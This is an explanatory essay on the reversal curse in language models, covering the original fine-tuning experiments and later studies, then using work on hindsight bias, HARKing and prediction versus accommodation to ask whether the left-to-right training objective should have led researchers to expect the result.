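# The Reversal Curse and the Left-to-Right Training Objective: Prediction or Hindsight?

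## What did the reversal curse experiments find?

The reversal curse is a failure of large language models to use a fact in the reverse of the order in which they learned it. A model trained on sentences like "A is B" can learn to produce B when prompted with A without becoming any more likely to produce A when prompted with B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*, called it surprising, and published the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations the following year. Their usual example is "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space". A model that had seen the fact only in that order might answer "Who was Valentina Tereshkova?" correctly and still fail on "Who was the first woman to travel to space?". Texts about Tereshkova often state the fact in both orders, so a clean test needs facts that nobody has written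 about before.

The letters are slightly misleading shorthand. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, the effect goes beyond sentences with the verb "is", and swapping the two names does not always give a true sentence. If Mary is Tom's mother, the reversed fact is that Tom is Mary's son. Reversing a fact therefore means replacing the relation with its inverse as well as swapping the names. Below, the forward direction means the order in which a fact appeared in training, and the reverse direction means the opposite order.

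### The loss for one sentence

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The left-to-right, or autoregressive, objective trains the model to give high probability to each next token of real text, given only the tokens before it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the total and a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. After each batch of text, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the total loss.

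Take one of the invented facts from the 2023 paper, cut short to "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies", and pretend that each word is a single token. The loss for the sentence is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L = {} & -\log P(\text{Uriah}) \\
& -\log P(\text{Hawthorne} \mid \text{Uriah}) \\
& -\log P(\text{composed} \mid \text{Uriah Hawthorne}) \\
& -\log P(\text{Abyssal} \mid \text{Uriah Hawthorne composed}) \\
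& -\log P(\text{Melodies} \mid \text{Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal})
\end{aligned}
$$

If A is the name and B is the title, the last two lines score B given A. The first two lines score A, so the name is also a prediction target (a token whose probability the loss scores), but no title precedes it. Training on these two lines raises the probability that a document begins with this name. No line scores A given B, because that would require text in which the title comes before the name. For example, "Abyssal Melodies was composed by Uriah Hawthorne" contributes −log P(Uriah | Abyssal Melodies was composed by), a term the earlier sentence never contributes.

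*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits Kitouni and colleagues with the view that the reversal curse is caused by which tokens a model learns to predict from which contexts, though models that can read a sentence in both directions still show some reversal failures. All five terms in the formula depend on the same weights, so a training step that lowers one of them can also shift probabilities that no term mentions. Language models rely on this spillover whenever they answer a question whose phrasing never appeared in their training text. The formula alone therefore cannot settle whether P(A given B) changes when training works only on P(B given A), and this has to be measured.

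### Facts in weights and facts in context

Nobody outside the companies that build large commercial models knows exactly what text they were trained on, so outside researchers can't be sure that a real fact appeared in that text in only one order. Experimenters can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a model on invented facts. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts, with the same kind of loss. The experimenter chooses every sentence in the set, and because the facts are invented, the model cannot have learned the reverse order anywhere else.

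The reversal curse concerns facts in a model's weights, meaning facts it learned in this way or in its original training. That training changed the weights, but the model can no longer consult the text. Information in the prompt is "in context", and the model can consult it while producing an answer.

### Invented celebrities

For Experiment 1, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of fictitious names and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They randomly divided the pairs into three groups of thirty. Training documents put the name first in one group and the description first in another. For the third group, they used both orders, in separate documents, hoping the model would learn that such facts can appear in either order. Each fact appeared in thirty paraphrases for each order its group used, which made 900 documents for each one-order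 group, 1,800 for the two-order group and 3,600 in all.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that comes in several sizes, on the whole set. The loss covered every token, including the opening words of each document, so the model was also trained to predict names at the start of sentences. For each fact, they tested the model on ten prompts it had not seen in training, some questions and some unfinished sentences, and counted a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the right name or description. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (weights), scored as follows.

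| Order in training | Test in the forward direction | Test in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The gap between 50.0% and 96.7% exists at least partly because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The main finding is in the right-hand column. A model that answered every description with one of the names it had seen *after* a description would also score zero on the name-first facts, so the score there is no better than the worst possible guessing strategy would get.

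Exact match can miss partial learning, since training might have raised the probability of the right name without making it the most likely reply. So Berglund and colleagues also compared the log-probability of the correct name, given its description, with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million parameters up, with three training runs for each size. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven of them the random name had a slightly higher log-probability on average. There was also no trend with model size. Each comparison used thirty names, so it could have missed a very small increase. This is still much stronger evidence than a low exact-match score, because the comparison would have detected a reverse link that the model had learned only weakly.

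People also recall sequences less well backwards. Most adults, for example, recite the alphabet more slowly from Z to A. Berglund and colleagues discuss this parallel cautiously, because the models in Experiment 1 showed no ability at all in the reverse direction and the researchers know of no effect as stark in humans.

Much of the paper tests whether a different training set-up would let the model answer in reverse. Besides using the thirty two-way facts and the paraphrases, the team varied the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of documents per step, across twenty combinations for the smallest GPT-3 and twelve for Llama-7b, a model from Meta's Llama-1 family with seven billion parameters. Accuracy in the reverse direction stayed near zero under every setting. They also enlarged the data to 100 facts per group with 100 paraphrases each, 40,000 documents in total.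 The small GPT-3 trained on this data got 99.9% on description-first facts in the forward direction and 0.0% in reverse. Finally, they tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short string of artificial input placed before the prompt. Llama-7b learned a single fact this way from thirty wordings, but afterwards the correct description made the name no more probable than an unrelated description did. The prompt-tuning test covered only one fact and trained very few numbers, so the varied settings and the larger data set are stronger evidence. None of these tests can rule out that an untried set-up would work.

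The failure vanished when Berglund and colleagues put the sentence itself in the prompt, after three worked examples of the task, and then asked for the fact the other way round. All sizes of GPT-3 scored 100% on both kinds of fact, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% on one of them. A model of 350 million parameters could thus reverse a fact in its prompt, while a model five hundred times its size could not reverse one stored in its weights. Ignorance of what the inverse relation means therefore cannot explain the failure. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) comes to the same conclusion from controlled experiments that separate the order of the words from the meaning of the relation. It found that the models had learned the meaning and that word order was the obstacle. When the results of Berglund and colleagues appeared, The Decoder quoted Andrej Karpathy,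 a researcher at OpenAI, who described "patchy LLM knowledge" that generalises in one direction within the context window but not in others when asked.

### Instructions the wrong way round

Experiment 3 used instructions about how to reply instead of facts about people. It had 1,100 questions with set answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". In one version of the training data, each instruction gave the question before the answer, the order the model would later need (answer this question with this answer). In the other version, the answer came first (answer with this answer when you see this question). For 1,000 of the pairs, the data also included the question followed by its answer, to demonstrate following the instruction. The remaining 100 pairs had only the instruction, and the experiment tested whether the model would give the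 set answer when shown the question alone.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, five times each. When the instruction put the question before the answer, models of every size answered more than 80% of the held-out questions correctly. When the answer came first, accuracy stayed below 7% for every size and fluctuated throughout training. The few correct answers can be explained without reversal, because the answers are related in meaning to the questions, so a model that replies with a plausible answer from its training data will sometimes be right.

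This adds to the celebrity result because the training data demonstrated reversal as directly as it could without giving away the test. The answer-first data contained a thousand cases in which the instruction put the answer before the question and the matching exchange put the question first. The models learned those thousand exchanges but did not apply the reversal to the other hundred cases.

### Real celebrities and their parents

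The paper's best-known numbers come from Experiment 2, which involved no fine-tuning. The team asked GPT-4 for the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. This yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs out of a possible 2,000 (79%). When the team then gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity 33% of the time. For example, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked for her son.

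The example spread widely, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented celebrities. Berglund and colleagues suppose that the web names the child before the parent far more often than the reverse. This is plausible, but they could not check it because the training data are unknown, and they say that the experiment is not a direct test of the reversal curse. The two questions also differ in more than order, since the film star's name appears very often in text and his mother's rarely does. A model that simply did worse on obscure names would produce a similar gap.

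The list also includes only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent when given the child. Its child-to-parent score on this list is therefore 100% by construction, and the 79% and the 33% are percentages of different totals. Some of the drop comes from selection alone. A list of parents whose children GPT-4 could name would have biased the comparison in the opposite direction.

GPT-4 may also withhold answers, because OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals, and the parents of celebrities are mostly private individuals. To test this, the team ran the questions on Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Refusal therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the objections about the unknown data and the rare names remain.

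The 33% figure is also uncertain. The prompt asked for any child, and a parent may have several, so the team asked each question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. A chart in the same paper shows 28% for GPT-4. The difference may come from averaging, since the chart's GPT-3.5 figure is an average over ten tries. Berglund and colleagues add that small changes to the prompt could raise the score.

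### Newer models

These experiments tested models that are now several generations old. Newer models still show the failure, though it looks different depending on whether researchers teach a model a new fact in one order or ask it about the real world.

The reversal curse is nearly as stark as before when models learn new facts. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on forward facts alone and found a success rate near zero in reverse. A specially designed data recipe raised it to 50%. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) is more telling because it tested a large commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it fine-tuned on the 2023 celebrity data. The training included an exercise in which the model had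 to output a random name from the set with no description before it, so that every name would be a prediction target at least once. Plain fine-tuning still failed in reverse, and sixteen attempts at each question did no better than one.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer kind of model, can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether this would help. They trained the model on sample chains written by a second model, then rewarded it for right answers, holding out thirty names for the test. The trained model improved well beyond chance. A sample of its reasoning shows how it searches for the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It generates the name Cassidy Hammond, then the description that goes with it, the architect of a floating city, and rejects the name. It does the same with Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard champion,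 and continues through some twenty invented people.

In this procedure, the model lists candidate names and checks each one from name to description, the direction in which it learned the facts, so it never has to retrieve a name from a description. The method fails if the right name isn't among the candidates, and the model often gets the checks wrong. Its accuracy on a single try remained low, well below what the same model achieved with the training data in its prompt. The data set also held only 120 names, and a model asked about an obscure real person would have no such short list to work through. Chaudhry and colleagues found the same division in a second data set, which contained invented categories and their properties. Reasoning helped a great deal when a chain of other learned facts led to the answer, and much less when only a direct reversal could give it.

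The reversal curse appears milder on questions about the real world. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asks for whichever of two things the Wikipedia text mentions later, and a reverse question asks for the one it mentions earlier. To separate failures of recall from ignorance, they counted only facts that a model could complete when it saw the original passage up to the missing word. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the thirteen models did worse in reverse. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed completely on invented celebrities.

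A nine-point gap is much smaller than the gap between 96.7% and 0.1%, but the two figures measure different things. A fact that Wikipedia states in one order will often appear in the other order elsewhere. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reports that reversal failures largely go away when training includes both orders, so a model tested on well-documented facts would show only the remaining effect. The study by Calderon and colleagues is a larger and more careful version of Experiment 2, but it also doesn't establish which orders the training data included.

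Reasoning narrowed the gap for nine of the thirteen models. For GPT-5 it fell from nine points to two. Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, and they conclude that the models hold the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. That conclusion seems premature, because a multiple-choice question puts the missing name in the prompt. A model can then go from name to description, the way it learned the fact, and check which option fits. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with candidates it listed itself. We would therefore expect good multiple-choice scores whether or not the weights hold a link from B to A.

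*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning helps with one-step facts, using an example that involves no reversal. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered incorrectly without reasoning and correctly after listing the kings in order. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the experimenters put the list, minus the answer, in the prompt, while meaningless filler of the same length did not help. Related facts in context can evidently help a model recall a fact that it doesn't recall from the question alone. Some of GPT-5's gain on reverse questions may come from this effect rather than from searching through candidates, but we can't determine that from the scores alone.

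The newest of the thirteen models in these tests are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and none of the thirteen is from Anthropic. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published reversal test of newer frontier models, and no experiment that teaches one of them a new fact in one order and tests it in the other.

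## What separates a prediction from an explanation found afterwards?

Either result could have seemed easy to explain afterwards. The models failed in reverse, and the loss formula seems to explain why, because it has no term for the name given the description. If they had succeeded, someone could have pointed to the weights that all the terms share. To judge the explanation, we need to know how far people can trust their sense of what they would have expected, and how much support a theory gains from a fact its supporters already knew.

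### Experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable after learning that it happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original 1975 article, describes three of the classic experiments on it, all with students at Israeli universities.

In Experiment 1, each student read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and saw four possible outcomes. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of students did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups read the same passage with an added sentence stating one of the outcomes as fact. Each group got a different outcome, so three of the four read something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, based on the passage. The English-speaking students gave these average estimates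 for the war.

| Outcome | Students who did not know the ending | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Each figure in the right-hand column comes from a different group. They add up to 171%, although only one of the outcomes could have happened.

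Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who did not know the ending. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff also expressed the effect in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Learning the outcome multiplied its odds by 1.2 to 3.5, and roughly doubled them on average.

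The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The students rated the relevance of every statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. In the Hebrew version, students who thought the British had won gave an average of 5.78 to the statement that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11, and those who did not know the ending gave it 4.28.

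Some of this increase could be reasonable, as Fischhoff concedes, because someone who learns that the British won has learned something about how such wars go. In Experiment 2, 80 students therefore read an outcome but were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points on average, and the difference from the earlier 10.8 was not statistically significant. In Experiment 3, students who had read an outcome guessed the answers of students who had not, and the gain was 8.7 points. Students in both experiments had good reason to ignore the outcome but mostly failed to.

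People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study with Beyth that asked people, just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events that hadn't. So a person's sincere claim to have expected a result is weak evidence that they did.

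Attempts to replicate the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated Experiment 2 in 2021 with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Pinto did not find the effect in 2024, nor did Seda and colleagues in 2025, who concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. Hindsight bias is a reason to ask for better evidence than memory, but we can't infer from these results how much it distorted any particular reader's judgement.

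### Obvious findings that were false

Decades before Fischhoff, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld made a related point by tricking his readers. Lazarsfeld (1949) reviewed the first two volumes of *The American Soldier*, a work about American troops in the Second World War. The reports drew on more than 200 separate studies, according to the SSRC, the research council that received the money for the work.

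Lazarsfeld expected readers to object that surveys only confirm what everyone knows, so he listed the opposite of several survey findings and added a quick explanation to each. He wrote that soldiers from the countryside were in better spirits than soldiers from cities because they were used to hardship, and that southerners coped better than northerners with the climate of the Pacific islands because they were used to heat. He told readers that the findings were reversed only after he had listed them.

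The trick shows that plausible explanations are easy to come up with. Rural soldiers were used to hardship, but city soldiers were perhaps more used to crowds and to taking orders. Either explanation sounds sufficient until one hears the other, and we couldn't have used either to predict which group would be happier. The trick can't measure hindsight bias as an experiment can, because it comes with no count of how many readers it fooled.

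Explanations that come after a surprising result are not always this empty. Toby (2019), a former research assistant to Samuel Stouffer, who directed the army research, recalls a real finding about promotion. Men in the air corps, where promotion was common, were less satisfied with their prospects than military policemen, for whom it was rare. The usual explanation is that soldiers compared themselves with the men around them, so an airman who had not risen felt passed over. Researchers can test this idea outside the army.

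### Hypotheses written after the results

Researchers can also write up a hypothesis that came from their results as if they had held it beforehand. The psychologist Norbert Kerr named this practice in *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". In an example from FORRT's glossary entry *HARKing*, a researcher finds an effect in one subgroup and then writes an introduction that predicts it.

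The danger is greatest when the data contain many patterns to choose from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a study that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations would probably appear by chance. Readers can allow for this if they know about all the pairs, but not if they see only a strongly correlated one written up as a prediction. Mark Rubin's summary of *The Costs of HARKing* compares this practice to a sharpshooter firing at a barn wall and then painting targets around the holes.

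In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin (2022) nevertheless doubts that the practice has done much damage. He argues that the twelve costs Kerr suggested are misconceived, have other causes, lack evidence, or ignore the protection that peer review and open data give. HARKing's overall effect on science matters less here than the fact that it keeps readers from knowing how many other hypotheses the researcher could have written down.

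Rubin's earlier article, *When Does HARKing Hurt*, includes two further variants. In one, researchers search the literature after seeing their results and present a hypothesis they find as their own starting point. In the other, they leave out a hypothesis that the results contradicted. Something similar can happen without dishonesty when a field discusses a surprising result. People find old remarks that fit it, while those who expected the opposite have little reason to say so. Berglund and colleagues did the reverse of HARKing when they called their own result surprising, but some readers claimed to have known it all along.

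### Does it matter which came first?

If nobody misremembers anything, does a fact still support a theory more when the theory predicted it? Philosophers usually contrast prediction with accommodation. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without such design. A theory can therefore predict a fact that is already known. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not account for, but Einstein is usually thought not to have used this in building general relativity, so his theory counts as having predicted it.

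The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the classic argument in 1921 that timing is irrelevant. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason, not the timing, makes the hypothesis stronger. A guess does not become better supported just because someone made it before the evidence arrived.

At the other extreme, some philosophers have held that a theory gets no support from facts used to build it, since those facts had no chance of refuting it. Simple cases count against this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which someone computes the average of a class's test scores and then hypothesizes that this is the average. The hypothesis comes entirely from the data, yet it is as certain as the arithmetic.

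Still, many people feel that a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from being fitted to it afterwards. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, ask us to imagine three scientists. One makes a prediction and then confirms it. Another collects evidence and alters her theory to fit. A third does the same in secret and then announces the known result as a prediction. The third is plainly deceiving people, but if it made no difference to support whether the theory or the evidence came first, her lie would only be about something incidental.

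In an example from Patrick Maher, one man watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another man writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out right. Both men now hold the same theory, and the same 99 tosses fit it, yet we would trust only the second man about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in about 6 × 10²⁹, so he very probably has some method, whereas the first man only needed to remember what he saw.

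Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between heads and tails, and both men say that the next will be tails. We now trust them almost equally, because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's version, prediction mattered because it was our only sign that the results followed a pattern. Most philosophers who favour prediction now hold a view of this kind, called weak predictivism, in which a successful prediction is a sign of some other merit in the theory and counts for less once we can inspect that merit directly.

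This largely reconciles Keynes with the intuition. He was right that the date itself adds no support, but outsiders rarely know all of a theorist's reasons, and they can learn something about those reasons from the date.

### Fudging and overfitting

Peter Lipton argued that accommodation invites fudging, because a theorist who has to fit a known fact may bend the theory in ways that nobody would have chosen otherwise. A theorist who doesn't yet know the fact can't bend the theory to fit it. Chemists once believed that burning substances released a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. A critic could reject this without knowing its history, since nothing else has negative weight. But theorists are poor judges of whether their own changes are coherent, so outsiders may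 reasonably be more suspicious when they learn that the theorist already knew the fact.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the worry a more exact form. Real measurements contain random error. A sufficiently complicated curve can pass through almost any set of points, but it then follows the errors as well as the underlying relation and does badly on new points. Statisticians call this overfitting. One way to guard against it is the Akaike Information Criterion, which in the form used here scores a family of curves as

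$$
\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k
$$

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term rewards a close fit and the second charges for the flexibility that made it possible. If we can compute this score for two theories, Hitchcock and Sober see no further advantage in having predicted the data. If we can't, a correct prediction is evidence that the theorist did not overfit. They also give a case where accommodation is harmless: someone measures a desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide.

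Explanations of trained models are mostly in words, so their flexibility lies in assumptions that people can add or drop, not in parameters that can be counted. John Worrall discusses a comparable case, the wave theory of light, which says that light is a wave but leaves open the wavelength of sodium light. An experimenter can work out this wavelength from the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. Because the bands were used to set the wavelength, they support the completed theory only if there is some independent reason to think that light is a wave. An assumption added to a verbal explanation after the result is known plays the same role as the wavelength.

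Dellsén points out an advantage of explanations found afterwards. A scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to manipulate or invent data that confirm it, but nobody can have faked data to suit a hypothesis that came later. This matters less for the reversal curse because other groups have since found it in their own experiments.

### Evidence that everyone already knows

Bayesian accounts of evidence run into a difficulty with known facts. A Bayesian measures belief by probability and says that evidence E supports a theory T if learning E raises the probability of T. Bayes's rule gives the new probability:

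$$
P(T \mid E) = P(T)\,\frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E)}
$$

If everyone already knows the evidence E, then P(E) is 1. P(E | T) is also 1, so P(T | E) equals P(T). Read literally, this means that no known fact could support any theory T, and Mercury's orbit could not have supported general relativity. Clark Glymour raised this "problem of old evidence" in 1980 and counts it among the main limits of the Bayesian approach in *Why I am not a Bayesian* (Glymour, 1996).

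Colin Howson replied that one should use the probabilities one would have had without knowing E. E then counts as support again, but this method requires the kind of probability that Fischhoff's students could not reconstruct. A scientist can sometimes calculate it from an explicit model, while someone with only an informal opinion has to imagine not knowing the result.

Daniel Garber proposed that in such cases people learn something new about a fact they already knew. Physicists in 1915, he argued, already knew how Mercury moved and discovered that Einstein's theory implied this motion. Bas van Fraassen describes this answer in *The Problem of Old Evidence* and notes that Richard Jeffrey wanted to rename the difficulty "the problem of new explanation". A post of the same name as van Fraassen's paper, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, similarly attributes the problem to the limits of the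 human intellect, since people can have evidence for years without seeing its bearing. A reader who works out only after a result is published that it follows from some premises can therefore have learned something real, provided that it does follow.

Mayo goes further in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* (2017), arguing that Mercury's orbit was good evidence precisely because it was long known and every earlier attempt to explain it had been ad hoc, or made up for the purpose. These failures showed how hard the orbit was to explain without a correct theory. An explanation found afterwards can be true, and the fact it explains can be strong evidence for it.

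### The likelihood ratio

The size of the support is easiest to see when we compare two accounts. Let T be an account of some result E, and R a rival account. The odds form of Bayes's rule is

$$
\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid R)}
$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the result is under each account. Multiplying the prior odds between the accounts by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the result.

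Suppose an experiment can fail or succeed, and failure has a probability of 0.2 under the rival account. If we predicted failure with a probability of 0.95 under ours, and the experiment fails, the result favors our account by a ratio of 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. If the two accounts began equally probable and are the only candidates, ours now has a probability of 83%. But if we would really have said 0.5 beforehand, the ratio is only 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and the probability of our account rises only to 71%.

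| Probability of failure under our account | Change in odds if the experiment fails | Change in odds if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | × 4.75 | × 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | × 2.5 | × 0.625 |

The larger gain is fair because it came with a larger possible loss, shown in the right-hand column. Someone who put the probability of failure at 0.95 in advance would have seen the odds fall by a factor of 16 if the experiment had succeeded. For someone who would have said 0.5, the odds would have fallen much less. Hindsight hides this difference because, once the result is known, both may sincerely say that failure was 95% likely, and the second person then claims the larger gain without having taken the larger risk.

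Added assumptions can produce this error even when nobody misremembers anything. Suppose our account gives failure a probability of 0.95 if a further assumption holds and 0.05 if it doesn't, and nobody knew beforehand whether it held. If the assumption had a probability of 0.5, the account gave failure a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. After the failure, the assumption seems natural and people start to treat it as part of the account. The account and the assumption together gave failure a probability of 0.95, but before the experiment that combination was only half as probable as the account alone.

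These figures are invented, and a jump from 0.5 to 0.95 is far larger than the typical shift in Fischhoff's experiments. Doubling the odds would raise 0.5 to about 0.67 and the apparent likelihood ratio from 2.5 to 3.3. The formula contains no date, which fits Keynes's view. But timing matters because a number written down before the result can't have been adjusted to fit it.

### Four tests

Four questions help decide which number to give an account. They assess how much the result should count in the account's favor, so a true account can still do badly on some of them.

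- Did anyone record the forecast before the result? A dated statement removes the dependence on memory. An old remark that someone finds afterwards also counts, but we should ask whether anyone searched as hard for remarks that pointed the other way.
- Did the forecast exclude the opposite outcome? The philosopher Karl Popper held that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions. "The model may struggle with this" is compatible with almost any score, so it deserves something near 0.5 even if its author wrote it down years earlier. "Accuracy will be no better than chance" could have turned out plainly false.
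- Could the same premises have explained the opposite outcome? One can try Lazarsfeld's trick on oneself by imagining that the experiment came out the other way and writing the explanation. If this takes no new premises and sounds about as good, the premises did not favour the actual result by much. If it needs an assumption that there was independent reason to reject, they did.
- Does the account yield new predictions? Once the two-slit experiment has fixed the wavelength of sodium light, the wave theory also says what pattern the same light should make through a single slit, and nobody used that pattern to set the number. An account that lacks a recorded forecast can never acquire one for the original result, but its supporters can still say what it implies for experiments that nobody has run.

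## What would the training objective have led one to expect?

One way to test an explanation is to ask whether its premises could have explained the opposite result equally well. The left-to-right objective does badly on this test. Someone who understood it well in the summer of 2023, but didn't know of the coming experiments, could have argued either that a model trained on "A is B" would infer "B is A" or that it would fail to. Berglund and colleagues, who reported the failure, gave the argument for expecting success in their paper's introduction.

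### A forecast of failure and a forecast of success

The loss formula gives a reason to expect failure, because a sentence of the form "A is B" adds no term for A given B. Training changes the weights only to lower the loss, so this sentence creates no pressure to raise the probability of A given B. If a model learns only what the loss scores, training on the sentence will not make it more likely to produce the right name when given the description.

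The premise of this forecast is false as stated. The test questions in Experiment 1 used wordings that never appeared in training, so the loss included no term for them even in the forward direction. When the description came first in both training and test, the largest GPT-3 still answered 96.7% of them correctly. Anyone who predicts failure in reverse therefore has to explain why learning carries over to a new wording but not to a new order, and the missing term can't be the reason because it is missing in both cases.

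The argument for success starts from how people write. An article may say that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space, and then begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova". Berglund and colleagues state the general claim in a footnote. Let n be a name and d a description, and suppose that the sentence "n is d" occurs in the training text. Let n′ and d′ be another name and description that both occur in the text, but paired at random. Then

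$$
P(\text{“}d\text{ is }n\text{”}) > P(\text{“}d'\text{ is }n'\text{”})
$$

where P is the probability that a sentence appears in text of this kind. The claim doesn't require reversed sentences to be common. They only have to be more common than random pairings, which is hard to doubt, although the paper offers it as an intuition and gives no counts. A model that predicted text well would make use of this regularity. After training on "A is B", it would raise the probability of "B is A". Berglund and colleagues call such a model a good meta-learner, since it would have learned from its text how one sentence bears on others, and they conclude that left-to-right language models are not good meta-learners in this sense.

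### How much a good predictor would save

A small invented example shows how much the regularity helps. A text states 1,000 facts in the form "A is B", each with a unique name and description. A model trains on these sentences until it fits them perfectly. Then 50 of the facts appear in reverse, so the model has to predict the name from the description.

A model that has learned nothing in reverse can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 1,000 names. Its loss on the right name is then −log(1/1000), or about 6.9 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that gives the right name a probability of 1/2 has a loss of only 0.7 nats. The difference is about 6.2 nats for each reversed sentence and about 311 for all 50.

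| Probability of the right name after its description | Loss on the 1,000 forward sentences (nats) | Loss on the names in the 50 reversed sentences (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6,908 | 691 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,908 | 345 |
| 1 in 2 | 6,908 | 35 |
| 1 | 6,908 | 0 |

The middle column is the same in every row because each forward sentence has a loss of 6.9 nats on the name and zero on the description, regardless of how the model would continue a sentence that starts with the description. The other 950 facts add no loss either, since they never appear in reverse, so in this example reversal lowers the loss on some sentences without raising it on any others.

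The gain is smaller but still positive if descriptions predict names poorly. Suppose only one in ten of the sentences that begin with a description continues with the expected name, and the rest continue with some other name at random. The best prediction then gives the expected name a probability of 1/10, a hundred times its starting value, and still lowers the loss by about 0.37 nats per sentence on average.

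The actual experiment offered more to gain than this invented example. Sixty of its ninety facts appeared with the name first, and thirty of those sixty also appeared with the description first, so the rate of reversal was 50%, compared with 5% in the example. The starting probabilities were also lower. In eleven of the twelve GPT-3 runs, the average log-probability of the right name in the reverse test was about −10.6, a probability of one in 40,000. Raising that to 1/2 would reduce the loss on the name by almost ten nats.

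### Why a training step need not collect the saving

The training procedure works on one batch of text at a time. Given the sentence "A is B", it uses the gradient to find the direction in which a small change to the weights lowers the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. Whether or not the reversed sentence appears later in training, it has no influence on this step. Berglund and colleagues call the update myopic for this reason. They say it would be rational for the update to store information about A with B as well as information about B with A, but that the update depends only on how well the model predicts B from A.

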